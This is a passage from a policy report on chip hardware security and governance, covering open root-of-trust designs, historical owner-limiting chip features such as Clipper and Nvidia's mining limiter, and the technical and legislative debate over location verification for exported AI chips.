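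Microsoft and Google, two of the founders, are also very large buyers of chips. SemiAnalysis, which talked to engineers at the launch, concluded in *Caliptra* that the two companies would require the block in all the computing, networking and storage-controller chips they bought. It thought the project began because they wanted different kinds of root of trust. Without a common design, a supplier to both might have had to build two.

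Microsoft reports "broad adoption" of Caliptra since the first release, though as a founder it has an interest in saying so. It has also helped to add signatures that resist quantum computers. CHIPS Alliance listed speakers from Intel and Marvell, as well as the four founders, for sessions on Caliptra and a related project at the Open Compute Project's October 2026 summit. Interest has therefore spread to other large chipmakers, but it is unclear how many of the chips now in data centres contain Caliptra.

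OpenTitan, an earlier open design, took about seven years to reach a consumer product. Google and its partners started it in 2019 as a root of trust that could be built as a separate chip. Machine Herald (2026), citing Google's announcement, reported in March that the first chips, made by Nuvoton, were shipping in two Dell Chromebooks and that Google planned to use OpenTitan in its data centres later that year. As with Caliptra, the company promoting the design could also buy chips that used it.

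### Where outside researchers can contribute

In *Trusted Hardware for AI Workloads*, a talk at a security conference, Egan (2025) argued that chipmakers and cloud companies were designing protection for AI systems with little help from other security experts. Egan works at Deep Science Ventures, which creates science start-ups, and with the UK research agency ARIA. She said three areas needed outside work: efficient attestation and key management for large groups of chips, secure links between chips, and protection for the memory attached to them.

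Later findings support her list. The Dresden research exposed a weakness in attestation, encrypted links still slow training on eight GPUs by 10 to 13%, and the interposer attacks showed how weak memory protection can be. Egan added that companies will adopt solutions only if they preserve speed and work with existing code. Microsoft's researchers had assumed much the same when they set out their requirements for a GPU.

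Access is a practical obstacle for outside researchers. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes Nvidia's system as proprietary and hard to inspect, and its account of how the system works had to be pieced together. Intel has opened TDX to detailed reviews by Google and Microsoft, but both are large customers. Academics without that buying power can work on Caliptra and OpenTitan without a chipmaker's permission, and a fix that the Caliptra project accepts could reach several companies' chips.

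## Features that limited the owner: Clipper, the Pentium III serial number and Nvidia's mining limiter

Confidential computing depends on the machine's owner not tampering with the hardware. Some other chip features work against what the owner might want to do. In 1993 the US government announced Clipper, an encryption chip that let police decode calls. In 1999 Intel gave each Pentium III processor a serial number that others could use to identify the computer. In 2021 Nvidia halved the speed at which some of its gaming cards could mine a cryptocurrency. None of the three lasted long, but phone and console makers have kept much stricter limits in place for many years.

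### Clipper and the keys held by the government

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that fitted between a telephone's base and its handset and encrypted calls to anyone with the same device. Blaze (2011) writes in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that officials feared criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. The National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly designed an alternative. The government persuaded AT&T to use it, and AT&T recalled the original model.

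The alternative was the Clipper chip, which used a strong cipher that the NSA had designed and kept secret. Each chip had a serial number and its own key, and the government kept a copy of that key in escrow, split between two agencies. EPIC, a privacy group, lists them as the standards agency NIST and the Treasury. The two agencies' parts differed at each bit where the key was 1 and matched where it was 0. Neither agency could learn anything about the key from its own part.

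When two people started an encrypted call, their devices agreed on a temporary key. Each chip encrypted a copy of that key with its own key, added its serial number, encrypted both with a key common to all Clipper chips, and sent the resulting short block of data to the other chip. Police tapping the line could decrypt the block with the common key and read the serial number. With that number and their legal authorisation, they could get the two parts of the chip's key from the two agencies, combine them, decrypt the temporary key and decode the call.

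People in the US could legally encrypt their calls, but manufacturers needed a licence to export encryption products, which the government classed as munitions. Blaze writes that officials would not license encryption they could not break. Clipper gave manufacturers a way to sell strong encryption abroad.

The government also tried to create a market by buying the devices itself. The White House (1993) announced that the Attorney General would soon purchase several thousand. The government planned to buy 9,000 at about $1,000 each, and a presidential directive told the Attorney General to pay for them from a fund of forfeited assets. In February 1994 the Commerce Department approved Clipper's design as a voluntary federal standard, which the White House said would let agencies buy Clipper for telephones and modems.

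The promised order gave AT&T a reason to build the device, just as a large buyer can break the deadlock between hardware and software. But the device encrypted a call only if both parties had one, so thousands of them in federal offices were of little use to an ordinary company. The export rules were supposed to open up foreign sales, but foreign customers had even less reason to pay $1,000 for a telephone that the US government could tap.

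Researchers asked why criminals would choose Clipper encryption when the police had announced they could read it, and how the government would protect a growing database of keys. They also could not check the cipher, because it was secret. The New York Times (1994) reported that industry executives feared the voluntary standard would be a first step towards making the technology compulsory.

In 1994 Blaze, who worked at AT&T's own Bell Laboratories, found a way to use Clipper's encryption while preventing the government from recovering the keys. The NSA had given him a related device to test and agreed that he could publish the results. NIST (1994) replied that the technology had met its basic design objective and stressed that its use was voluntary.

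AT&T remained the only company to make a full product based on Clipper. The government proposed other forms of key escrow for several years, then gave up at the end of the decade and relaxed the export rules. Blaze thinks his paper may have hastened Clipper's end but that the plan would have failed anyway, because computers could increasingly encrypt data in software at almost no cost, while Clipper required a special chip. His explanation is convincing because fixing the flaw would not have made the chip cheaper or given buyers a reason to want escrow.

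The benefit to the police may also have been smaller than officials expected. Blaze cites the latest official report at the time, in which investigators met encryption in six of 3,194 wiretaps and still got the evidence in all six. Encrypted messaging has become much more common since then, so those numbers are weak evidence about wiretaps today.

### A serial number in every Pentium III

Intel announced in January 1999 that its next processor would have a unique number burned into each chip at the factory. *Report on the Intel Pentium III Processor Serial Number Feature* (Gladman, 1999) describes a new instruction that let software read the number.

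Intel explained its reasons in a briefing for PC makers, which The Register later published as *Intel Processor Serial Number Q&A for OEMs* (High, 2000). Companies could use the number to track their computers, and shoppers could combine it with a password to identify themselves online. Software companies could also have used it to tie a program to one machine, which would reduce piracy. Corporate IT departments stood to benefit, but home users would gain little, and many people feared that websites would use the number to track them across the internet.

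EPIC, JunkBusters and Privacy International called for a boycott, using a parody of the "Intel Inside" logo that read "Big Brother Inside". In the ACLU's *Privacy Downside to Intel Inside*, an official of the organisation compared the serial number to the Social Security number, which many US organisations use to identify people. The Newtown Bee, a Connecticut newspaper, reported that an Arizona legislator planned a bill to ban the chip's sale there. Another group asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate. Sun Microsystems already put serial numbers in its UltraSparc processors, but those went mostly into workstations and servers, not home PCs.

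Intel responded by supplying a program that turned the serial number off by default. Most PC makers also added a switch to the firmware, and some planned to ship their home computers with the number disabled. Once the number was off, software could not read it until the processor was reset. When the German magazine *c't* reported that it had found a way around this, Intel replied that its program checked the setting every 15 seconds and would turn the number off again.

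The public reaction may have been smaller than the headlines suggested. According to High, who prepared the briefing for Intel, the company received a hundred or more queries a day about privacy, compared with thousands a day in 1994, when the original Pentium was found to make division errors. Intel had an interest in playing down the protest. Even a modest campaign could do damage if the feature had few supporters.

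The serial number had few supporters, partly because it was a poor way to identify anyone. Schneier (1999), in *Intel's Processor ID*, pointed out that a website had to rely on software on the user's computer to report the number. A dishonest user could change that software to send a false number, while an honest one would lose some privacy. The TPM later addressed this problem by signing its replies. Turning the number off by default made it even less useful, because websites could not count on being able to read it.

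By April 2000 Intel had decided to leave the serial number out of Willamette, the design that became the Pentium 4. *Intel Nixes Chip-Tracking ID* (McCullagh, 2000) quotes an Intel source as saying that the gains "were not sufficient to overcome the bad rep". A management committee had reportedly heard objections from Intel's marketing, privacy and engineering staff.

Intel's spokesman denied that privacy groups had forced the change. He said that better technologies were emerging, including those of the alliance behind the TPM, which soon faced a privacy dispute of its own. The Register's *So farewell then, Intel PSN* (2000) noted that several of the alternatives Intel named had existed before the serial number. Intel also admitted that security companies had not adopted the feature, and Microsoft told The Register that it had never used the number and knew of no software company that had.

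These accounts are compatible. If banks and software makers had come to depend on the serial number, Intel would have had a reason to put up with the bad publicity. They had not, so Intel lost almost nothing by dropping the feature. Nextgov's *Intel* (2000) reports that the company had already agreed to work with PC makers to turn the number off during manufacturing.

McCullagh reports that the decision also removed Willamette's planned support for digital certificates in hardware, which banks and finance firms would have preferred. The protest over a weak identification feature may therefore have delayed a stronger one.

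### Nvidia slows down its own cards

Nvidia introduced its limiter to control who bought its graphics cards, with no government sponsor or campaign behind it. Gaming cards were good at mining cryptocurrencies such as Ethereum, which at the time rewarded people with new coins for running huge numbers of calculations. When the price of the coins rose, miners bought cards in bulk and gamers struggled to find any.

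Nvidia had faced this problem before, during a mining boom in 2017. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of NVIDIA Corporation* (2022), an order from the US financial regulator, the company's managers wanted to sell to miners while protecting the supply of cards for gamers, who brought in more than half of Nvidia's revenue. The company launched separate processors for mining. Without admitting or denying the findings, it later paid $5.5 million to settle charges that it had failed to tell investors how much mining had added to its gaming sales.

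In February 2021, during the next boom, Nvidia announced that its new RTX 3060 gaming card would mine Ethereum at about half speed. Nvidia would sell miners a separate line of cards, called CMP, without display outputs (Wuebbling, 2021, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*).

Nvidia's stated aim was to get cards to gamers, but it had other reasons too. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080*, notes that mining cards sold for higher prices. They also could not compete with new gaming cards once the boom ended, whereas a flood of used cards had cut into Nvidia's sales after the previous boom, in 2018. Nvidia could not make enough cards to meet demand in 2021, so it could turn some miners away without losing sales overall.

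The limiter depended on the driver (the software that lets the operating system use the card), the card's firmware and the chip itself. The driver checked for signs of Ethereum mining, which is easy to distinguish from gaming because it reads memory at random almost continuously. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia* (2021) quotes an Nvidia spokesman who said that a "secure handshake" between the three parts prevented anyone from removing the limiter. The card accepted only drivers and firmware with Nvidia's digital signature. Later cards also would not work with drivers too old to contain the limiter.

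Within three weeks of the card's launch, Nvidia undid much of this itself by releasing a test driver for developers that still contained code for removing the limit (Smith, 2021, *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*). The signature check did not help, because the driver was genuine. Nvidia withdrew it, but people had already made copies. Smith estimated that a card running at full speed could earn about $5 a day in profit. At that rate, an RTX 3060 bought at its $329 list price would pay for itself in 66 days. At half speed it would take at least twice as long, which made the card less attractive to miners but not worthless.

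Nvidia continued anyway, and in May 2021 Wuebbling announced in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards would have the limit too. Because these models had gone on sale without it, card makers labelled the new versions "Lite Hash Rate", or LHR. Nvidia did not slow down cards that people already owned. By early 2022, nearly all the desktop gaming cards it shipped in that generation had the limiter, according to the company's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2022 Results*.

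Within weeks, some mining programs got around part of the limit and recovered 70 to 80% of full speed, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia's anti-cryptomining GPUs have finally been 100% unlocked*. In May 2022 the mining company NiceHash announced that its software could fully unlock some of the cards (The Block, *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround*, 2022).

The reason for the limiter disappeared on 15 September 2022, when Ethereum switched to a system that does not need mining. Four weeks later, TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) reported that a new driver had removed the limit, although Nvidia's release notes did not mention it. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) reported a test in which an RTX 3080 Ti's speed at mining a similar currency rose from 75 to 103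 million calculations per second. The old speed was 73% of the new one, well above the half that Nvidia had intended.

It is hard to know whether the limiter left more cards for gamers. Nvidia admitted that it had little idea how much of its demand came from miners. Its special mining cards brought in $550 million in the financial year that ended in January 2022, equal to about 4% of its gaming revenue, and their sales had almost stopped by the last quarter. But even an imperfect limiter was worthwhile for Nvidia if it made gaming cards less profitable for miners while cards were scarce.

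In 2021 Nvidia chose to restrict mining on its customers' own cards, although it now argues against building "kill switches" into AI chips. It introduced the limiter within about six months of the start of the mining boom, without a law or an industry standard requiring it. The limiter probably needed little new circuitry, since Nvidia could add it to models already on sale, and Nvidia wrote the driver and firmware itself.

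### Limits that lasted

Chipmakers routinely sell chips with some parts disabled. A factory can burn out tiny fuses inside a chip to switch off processor cores permanently, either because the cores are faulty or because the company wants a cheaper model. In 1991 Intel began selling the 486SX, a version of its 486 processor without a working maths unit. Early 486SX chips contained the unit, but Intel had disabled it.

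Selling a deliberately limited chip can benefit both the chipmaker and the buyer. Suppose a chip costs 50 to make, a film studio would pay 300 for it and a home user would pay 120. If the chipmaker sells only one version, it does best to charge 300 and sell only to the studio, for a profit of 250. Charging 120 would attract both customers but reduce the profit to 140. Now suppose the chipmaker also offers a version with half the cores disabled, which still costs 50 to make and is too slow for the studio but worth 100 to the home user. It can charge the studio 300 and the home user 100, for a total profit of 300, and the home user gets a chip that would otherwise have been too expensive.

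Buyers are less willing to accept disabled features when the company draws attention to them. In 2010 Intel tried selling a $50 code that unlocked disabled features in a cheap Pentium processor. Many people objected to paying again for something already inside the computer, and Intel ended the scheme the following year. But the practice has survived in other forms. CNAS notes that some chip companies sell operating licences that let them deactivate certain features remotely.

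Start-up locks restrict owners much more. When an iPhone starts, code built into the chip blocks any operating system that Apple has not signed. CNAS credits this with deterring theft and keeping out unauthorised apps. It also helps Apple control which apps people can install, and so charge developers a commission. Console makers use similar locks to block pirated games and collect a fee on each game sold, which lets them sell the console cheaply.

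People have broken these locks too. In 2018 researchers published a flaw in the start-up code of the Nintendo Switch's main chip, which came from Nvidia. The code was a permanent part of the chip, so Nintendo could not repair consoles it had already sold, but later consoles had a corrected version. Nintendo went on to sell more than 150 million Switches. Most owners had no reason to break the lock, and those who broke it risked a ban from Nintendo's online services.

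| Limit | Sponsor | What the buyer got | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper | US government | Encryption the police could open | Abandoned in the 1990s |
| Pentium III serial number | Intel | A way to track company PCs | Dropped from the next design |
| Lite Hash Rate | Nvidia | Possibly a better chance of finding a card | Removed after 20 months |
| Disabled cores | Chipmakers | A lower price | Still common |
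| Start-up locks | Phone and console makers | Less malware and theft, or a cheaper console | Still common |

The limits that lasted gave their sponsors a steady income, gave most buyers something in return, and could be repaired by their sponsors in the next model. Clipper's sponsor had to persuade other companies to build the product, and Intel had no important customer who would have objected to losing the serial number. Nvidia had the control it needed, but a miner with a thousand cards could make thousands of dollars a day by bypassing the limiter, far more than most people could gain by unlocking a phone.

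Commercial locks are weaker evidence about limits that serve a government, because the company that builds them usually profits from them. Colour laser printers are a closer comparison. For decades, many manufacturers have made printers that add a pattern of tiny yellow dots to each page, which investigators can use to find the printer's serial number. The dots are meant to help catch counterfeiters and do nothing for the buyer. Privacy groups have objected since at least 2005, but the dots cost almost nothing, don't stop anyone from printing, and are nearly invisible, so most owners have never had a reason to complain.

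## Location verification for exported AI chips

Location verification would check that an exported AI chip is still where its buyer said it would be. Like the yellow dots that let investigators trace a page to the laser printer that printed it, it would not stop the owner from using the device. Policy researchers worked out how to do this in 2024. In December 2025, Nvidia announced software that can estimate a chip's location, and a year later chip-tracking requirements were in the text of the annual US defence bill. Of the features that AI-governance researchers have proposed for chips, location verification has come closest to general use.

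### Why the US government wants to know

Since 2022 the US has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 of these chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The estimate is uncertain because it is based on the little over ten smuggling schemes that prosecutors and journalists have found, plus a guess at how many they missed.

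Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told Tavenner that factories outside the US make most of these chips. A chip may then pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user, and any of them can divert it. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a common method in which a shell company in a country such as Malaysia imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000.

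The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, has few staff to look for exported AI chips. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers for its article *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS has "no reliable way" to know where chips end up after the first export.

### Timing a signed reply

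Most researchers favour a method that uses a trusted server, called a landmark, at a known location. The landmark sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a private key built in by the chipmaker, as Nvidia's GPUs already do for attestation, and sends the result back. The landmark records how long the exchange took.

No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If a chip's reply arrives 10 milliseconds after a server sends its request, the signal travelled at most 3,000 km in the round trip, so the chip is within 1,500 km of the server. Light in optical fibre moves at about two-thirds of that speed, which reduces the limit to 1,000 km. A cautious verifier would use the larger figure, because a radio link can carry a signal faster than fibre.

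Suppose a landmark in Singapore checks a chip that should be in Johor, just across the Malaysian border. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 km away, and the Chinese mainland is farther. A signal to Hainan and back would take at least 13 milliseconds at the speed of light, or 20 in fibre. A reply within 10 milliseconds rules out both places, although it does not show where in the region the chip is. A reply after 30 milliseconds rules out neither, since the chip could be up to 4,500 km away.

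The landmark can query the chip repeatedly and use the fastest reply, which gives the tightest limit on the chip's distance. Network congestion, indirect cable routes and slow signing all add time, and nothing can make a reply arrive sooner than the distance allows. Each extra millisecond raises the limit by 150 km.

The same fact limits cheating, because an owner who delays the replies only makes the chip look farther away. If the owner moves the chip to Shenzhen and leaves an ordinary computer in Johor to answer for it, that computer has to forward the random number to Shenzhen and wait for the signature, and the added delay reveals the move. When several landmarks check the same chip, each reply time sets the radius of a circle around that landmark, and the chip must lie where all the circles overlap. Delays can only enlarge the circles, so the chip's real position stays inside them.

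The method is weakest near borders. If a data centre is 150 km from the Chinese border, a landmark next door to it would need a reply within 1 millisecond to show that a chip is not in China, and signing alone may take longer than that. The verifier cannot safely subtract a typical signing time, because someone who found a way to sign faster could then keep the chip farther away without being detected.

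Location verification also depends on the key staying inside the chip. Someone who extracts it can copy it to a computer in Johor, which will respond promptly to the landmark while the GPU is used in Shenzhen. Smugglers have the physical access needed for this attack. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel) proposes recognising each GPU by small physical differences in its hardware instead of by a key. The method identified GPUs correctly in up to 100% of cases, but only in small-scale tests.

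Disconnecting the chip from the internet is an easier way to avoid the check. The verifier then has to treat a missing response as suspicious, even though honest owners also have chips that are broken, in storage or on networks isolated for security. A failed check is a lead that investigators still have to follow up. They also need to know which chips exist and who should have them, so IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the 2024 paper that set out the method, recommends combining location verification with a central register of chips.

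### Accuracy, cost and a test on H100s

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, compared timing with other methods, including GPS. It found that timing is much less precise than GPS but is harder to fake and still precise enough for export controls. GPS signals are also too weak to pass through the walls of a data centre, according to Transformer.

Transformer reports that researchers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100, which went on sale before anyone proposed this use for it. They used ordinary rented servers from Google's cloud as landmarks. The demonstration showed that the existing hardware can produce the signed replies, so the feature does not require a new chip. It did not show how the method would perform against a skilled smuggler, or how often it would raise false alarms across hundreds of thousands of chips.

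IAPS estimated that the firmware update might cost less than $1 million and take as little as six months. Worldwide coverage would require 100 to 500 landmarks at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. AI Frontiers cites a Bloomberg report on more than 8,000 smuggled chips worth $300 million, or roughly $37,000 each. At the highest estimate, a year of landmarks would cost as much as about 340 of those chips. These estimates exclude the cost of staff to investigate alarms.

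Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen made a more detailed comparison for CSET. They assessed whether five kinds of method were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable: inspections in person, by mail and by video, inventory software, and automatic location checks. Only in-person inspections and automatic location checks based on timing met all four criteria.

They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different costs and amounts of smuggling. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed checks did. All the scenarios share the same model of how smugglers behave, so their number is less impressive than it sounds. But the consistent result suggests that the ranking doesn't depend on any one guess about costs. Feldgoise still saw serious limits to timed checks and recommended inspections as a supplement, especially after an alarm.

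### From a think-tank paper to Congress

Since the 1990s, cryptographers have studied how timing a device's reply can set an upper limit on how far away it is, mainly to stop people from relaying the signals of access cards and car keys. The think tanks applied the idea to export controls. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a technical brief with the same title as the IAPS paper, drew on interviews with seven professors in the US, Canada, Germany and Israel, and called the method practical to implement. The professors did not write the brief or endorse its conclusions.

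In May 2025, Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* reported that Google already tracked the location of its in-house AI chips, and of others in its data centres, for security. The report cited two people with direct knowledge of Google's operations, and Google did not comment. Google had an easier task than a government would, because it owned the chips and the buildings and had no reason to falsify the chips' locations.

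The same article described a bill planned by Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former particle physicist, that would have given the Commerce Department six months to write rules requiring location checks. Tom Cotton, a Republican senator, introduced the Chip Security Act that month, and Foster was among the eight members from both parties who introduced it in the House on 15 May. According to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025), the bill mainly sought to make companies such as Nvidia include technology to verify the location of their chips before exporting them.

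Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that month that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion," according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026), and he pointed out that one of the company's newest systems weighs nearly two tonnes. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 nonetheless called on the government to explore location verification. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, then told Bloomberg that officials were discussing both software and physical tracking, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House considering chip tracking to curb AI hardware smuggling*.

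### China's complaint and Nvidia's reply

At the end of July, China's internet regulator called Nvidia to a meeting about the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with the export limits. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the regulator as saying that US experts had "revealed" that Nvidia's chips could track their location and be shut down remotely. The regulator offered no other evidence. US advocates of such features had thus given the Chinese government grounds for saying that the chips already had them.

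Nvidia replied within a week in a blog post titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." The company denied that its chips had any of the three and argued that they never should, because hackers would eventually find and use a built-in way to control a chip. It cited the Clipper chip as a cautionary example.

In a timed check, the chip only responds to a signal and keeps working whatever the result, so the check is not a kill switch. It also gives the landmark no access to the data on the chip. *The Chip Security Act*, by the AI safety lobbying group CAIS Action Fund, uses this distinction to argue that Nvidia and the bill's supporters want the same thing. But Nvidia's commercial problem is what its customers believe. A foreign buyer who hears that the US government can locate every chip may reasonably wonder what else it can do, and can't inspect Nvidia's firmware to find out.

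It is hard to say how far China's regulator believed its own accusation. China was also trying to persuade its companies to buy domestic chips, and suspicion of Nvidia served that purpose.

### Nvidia builds a version of its own

In December 2025 Nvidia announced software, now called Fleet Intelligence, that lets customers monitor large numbers of GPUs. It mainly reports their power use, temperature, workload and errors. It can also estimate a GPU's location by measuring the communication delay between the GPU and Nvidia's servers. Nvidia planned to offer the location feature first on its Blackwell chips, which have better attestation than earlier generations. The software only reads information from the GPU and cannot switch it off.

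Customers choose whether to install the software. That makes it easier to sell, because honest companies benefit from knowing where their GPUs are and whether they are overheating, but smugglers will not install it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia confirmed the location function to Reuters but would not discuss whether it could prevent smuggling.

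The software made it harder for the industry to claim that tracking could not be done. But the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 that month.

In a November 2026 interview with MIT Technology Review, summarised by Newsroom America, Foster gave a different account of Nvidia's views. He said that Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this", but had never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions. Foster sponsors the bill, so he has an interest in this version of events, but it fits the rest of the evidence, since Nvidia had by then announced a product that did much of what he described.

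The two positions also conflict less than they appear to. Nvidia's engineers may have meant that a GPU can answer a timed challenge, which the H100 demonstration had shown. Nobody had run such a system across many countries and thousands of owners, some of them hostile, and that may have been the association's point.

On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang was due to testify to a Senate committee, Nvidia announced further measures (Dille, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*, 2026). The main one was that it would require certain overseas cloud companies to verify where its chips are, which had previously been optional (IANS, *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*, 2026).

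### What the bill would require

The Chip Security Act became easier for chipmakers to accept as it moved through Congress. The original bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to impose the requirement, but by March 2026 this had become a year. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, suspects that industry pressure extended the deadlines.

Bill Huizenga, the Republican who leads the bill in the House, had already drafted it as an amendment to the previous year's defence bill (Huizenga, in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*), but it was left out of the final law. He tried again in June 2026 with a new version (Huizenga, 2026, in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*), which would require Commerce to study the options first and report to Congress within 210 days. Commerce would then have to publish a proposed rule within 270 days and a final one within a year.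 Starting with a study is almost exactly what the chip industry's trade associations had asked for in July 2025, when they called the bill "burdensome" and wanted a review of technical feasibility before any legislation.

The main duty also became weaker. The March text required exporters to be able to verify "to the maximum extent practicable" whether someone had illegally diverted a chip. The June text replaces that phrase with "to the extent consistent with the recommendations" in Commerce's report, so the duty would be modest if the report were cautious.

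Commerce can choose among several methods and set different rules for different regions and companies.

| Method named in the June text | Who does the work | Main weakness | Change to the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic inspections or inventories | Inspectors at the data centre | Owners with notice can prepare | None |
| Periodic attestations by a US or other approved company | The company that controls the chips | Relies on the company's honesty and record-keeping | None |
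| Timed checks by a trusted landmark | Chipmaker and landmark operators | Stolen keys and chips that do not answer | Firmware or software |
| Other methods Commerce finds reliable | Depends on the method | Depends on the method | Depends on the method |

Two of the three specific methods require nothing from the chipmaker. "Attestation" in the second row means a statement by a company, so the chip doesn't have to sign anything. A US cloud company that runs its own data centre in Malaysia could satisfy the rule by certifying that its GPUs are all accounted for. If Commerce accepts paperwork and inspections, the bill could therefore become law without putting location checks into any more chips.

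The June text also says that nothing in it may be read as directing Commerce to require a kill switch, a mechanism that disables a chip outside a permitted area, or a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware. The exclusion of hardware changes addresses the complaint that major changes to a chip take two to three years. It also limits what the law can achieve, because the obvious remedy for stolen keys is stronger physical protection, which would require such changes. The text does not forbid Commerce from requiring kill switches, and it leaves Commerce's other enforcement powers unchanged, so CAIS Action Fund overstates the provision when it says that the act "explicitly forbids" them.

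The requirement covers exported GPUs and similar products designed or marketed for data centres. It leaves out ordinary processors, network switches and all chips inside the US. It applies to companies that design chips, not to factories that only make them.

Commerce may waive the rules only if they place an undue burden on US competitiveness and conflict with national security, and if its existing powers have failed to deal with a large supply of foreign chips that the rules don't cover. It must also send Congress a quantitative justification 30 days in advance.

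### The case for and against

Supporters do not expect location checks to end smuggling. Feldgoise argued that the checks would produce leads for BIS and force smugglers to spend money getting around them, though nobody can know how many would be deterred. AI Frontiers similarly argues that BIS could direct its limited staff to the most suspicious places. By this reasoning, a check that skilled attackers can defeat may still be worthwhile if it costs a few million dollars and most smugglers lack the skill to defeat it. In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, published by the conservative Heritage Foundation, Dorsey (2026) adds that the US has "no idea" where its most strategically important technology goes.

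The chip industry's best argument against a location-verification rule is that US chipmakers could lose foreign customers to Chinese rivals. A rule that binds every US chipmaker removes each one's fear of losing sales to the others by adopting the feature first, which is how Hastings and Sethumadhavan thought an outside authority could end the dilemma between rival chipmakers. But the rule would not bind Huawei, and if governments in the Gulf or South-East Asia distrust chips that report to Washington, some may accept slower Chinese ones. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* raises the same doubt about foreign trust, and also questions whether controls inside a chip can replace well-staffed enforcement agencies. Chinese chips remain well behind in quality and supply for now, so the immediate loss would probably be small, but it could grow as they improve.

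The June text offers chipmakers a possible benefit in return, since Commerce's report may recommend letting them export chips with location checks to more countries. The government once made a similar offer of export licences to makers of Clipper telephones, but foreign buyers want Nvidia's GPUs far more than they wanted those telephones.

Other critics think the requirement would do harm even if it worked. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects in *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) that the act would build an "attack surface", meaning places where hackers can try to get in. It also complains that adding the act to a must-pass defence bill inhibits debate. The security concern is reasonable, because a bug in firmware that answers messages from the internet could expose every GPU that runs it. But Nvidia's GPUs already sign attestations for customers, so a carefully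 limited check would add less risk than a new system. Under the June text, Commerce must prioritise reducing such risks when it considers stronger mechanisms later.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* questions whether location is the right thing to measure. A GPU in Singapore might run cloud services for an American company or train a model for an intermediary with ties to China, and its location would be the same in both cases. The 2027 defence bill includes a separate measure to close this gap, a licence requirement for remote access to AI chips, according to a former White House official whom Reuters interviewed.

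Some people who support the bill's aim think it is too weak. Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, points out that it calls for "periodic" inspections but not random ones, so an owner who knows the date can move chips before the inspectors arrive. Suppose a data centre should have 10,000 GPUs but has secretly sold 500. An inspector who asks to see 60 GPUs chosen at random by serial number has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.95^60). But if the owner has a week's notice and can borrow replacements with convincing labels, the chance could be close to zero.

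Another objection is political. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer that location checks make sense only while the US government wants to restrict China's access to chips. When the government allows Nvidia to sell a particular chip to China, that chip no longer needs tracking, and there is less reason to smuggle it.

### Firms that sell location checks

The bill would also create customers for companies that verify locations. GeoComply became known for checking that online gamblers were in places where betting is legal. It now offers chip companies and exporters a similar service, described in *Location verification for export controls*, and it co-wrote *The Chip Security Act* (2026), a paper urging Congress to pass the bill. Its experience is relevant because gamblers also try to fake their location. But a smuggler who can make thousands of dollars on each chip can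 afford much more elaborate deception than a gambler.

Lucid Computing, a start-up led by Kristian Rönn, uses the attestation built into existing GPUs to help data-centre operators prove where their AI chips are. Like the companies selling CHERI designs, Lucid can develop a product without waiting for a large chipmaker to adopt the idea. However, it depends on Nvidia's keys and firmware, and Nvidia now offers its own location software. A start-up's best remaining advantage may be independence, since a regulator might not want to rely on a chipmaker's word about its own customers.

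Six companies that track international shipments of sensitive technology signed a letter backing the bill, according to Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China*, which cites NBC News. They argued that the bill would make American chip companies more competitive. All six could gain business from a mandate, so the letter is weak evidence for that claim. It is better evidence that several firms think they can do the tracking, which is relevant to the industry's complaint that the mandate may be infeasible.

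Tracking does not have to depend on the finished chip. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes how companies used to send employees to watch a production run and follow every sealed crate to its destination, which was expensive and open to abuse. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* lists checks that governments could have in place within about a year.

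### Into the 2027 defence bill

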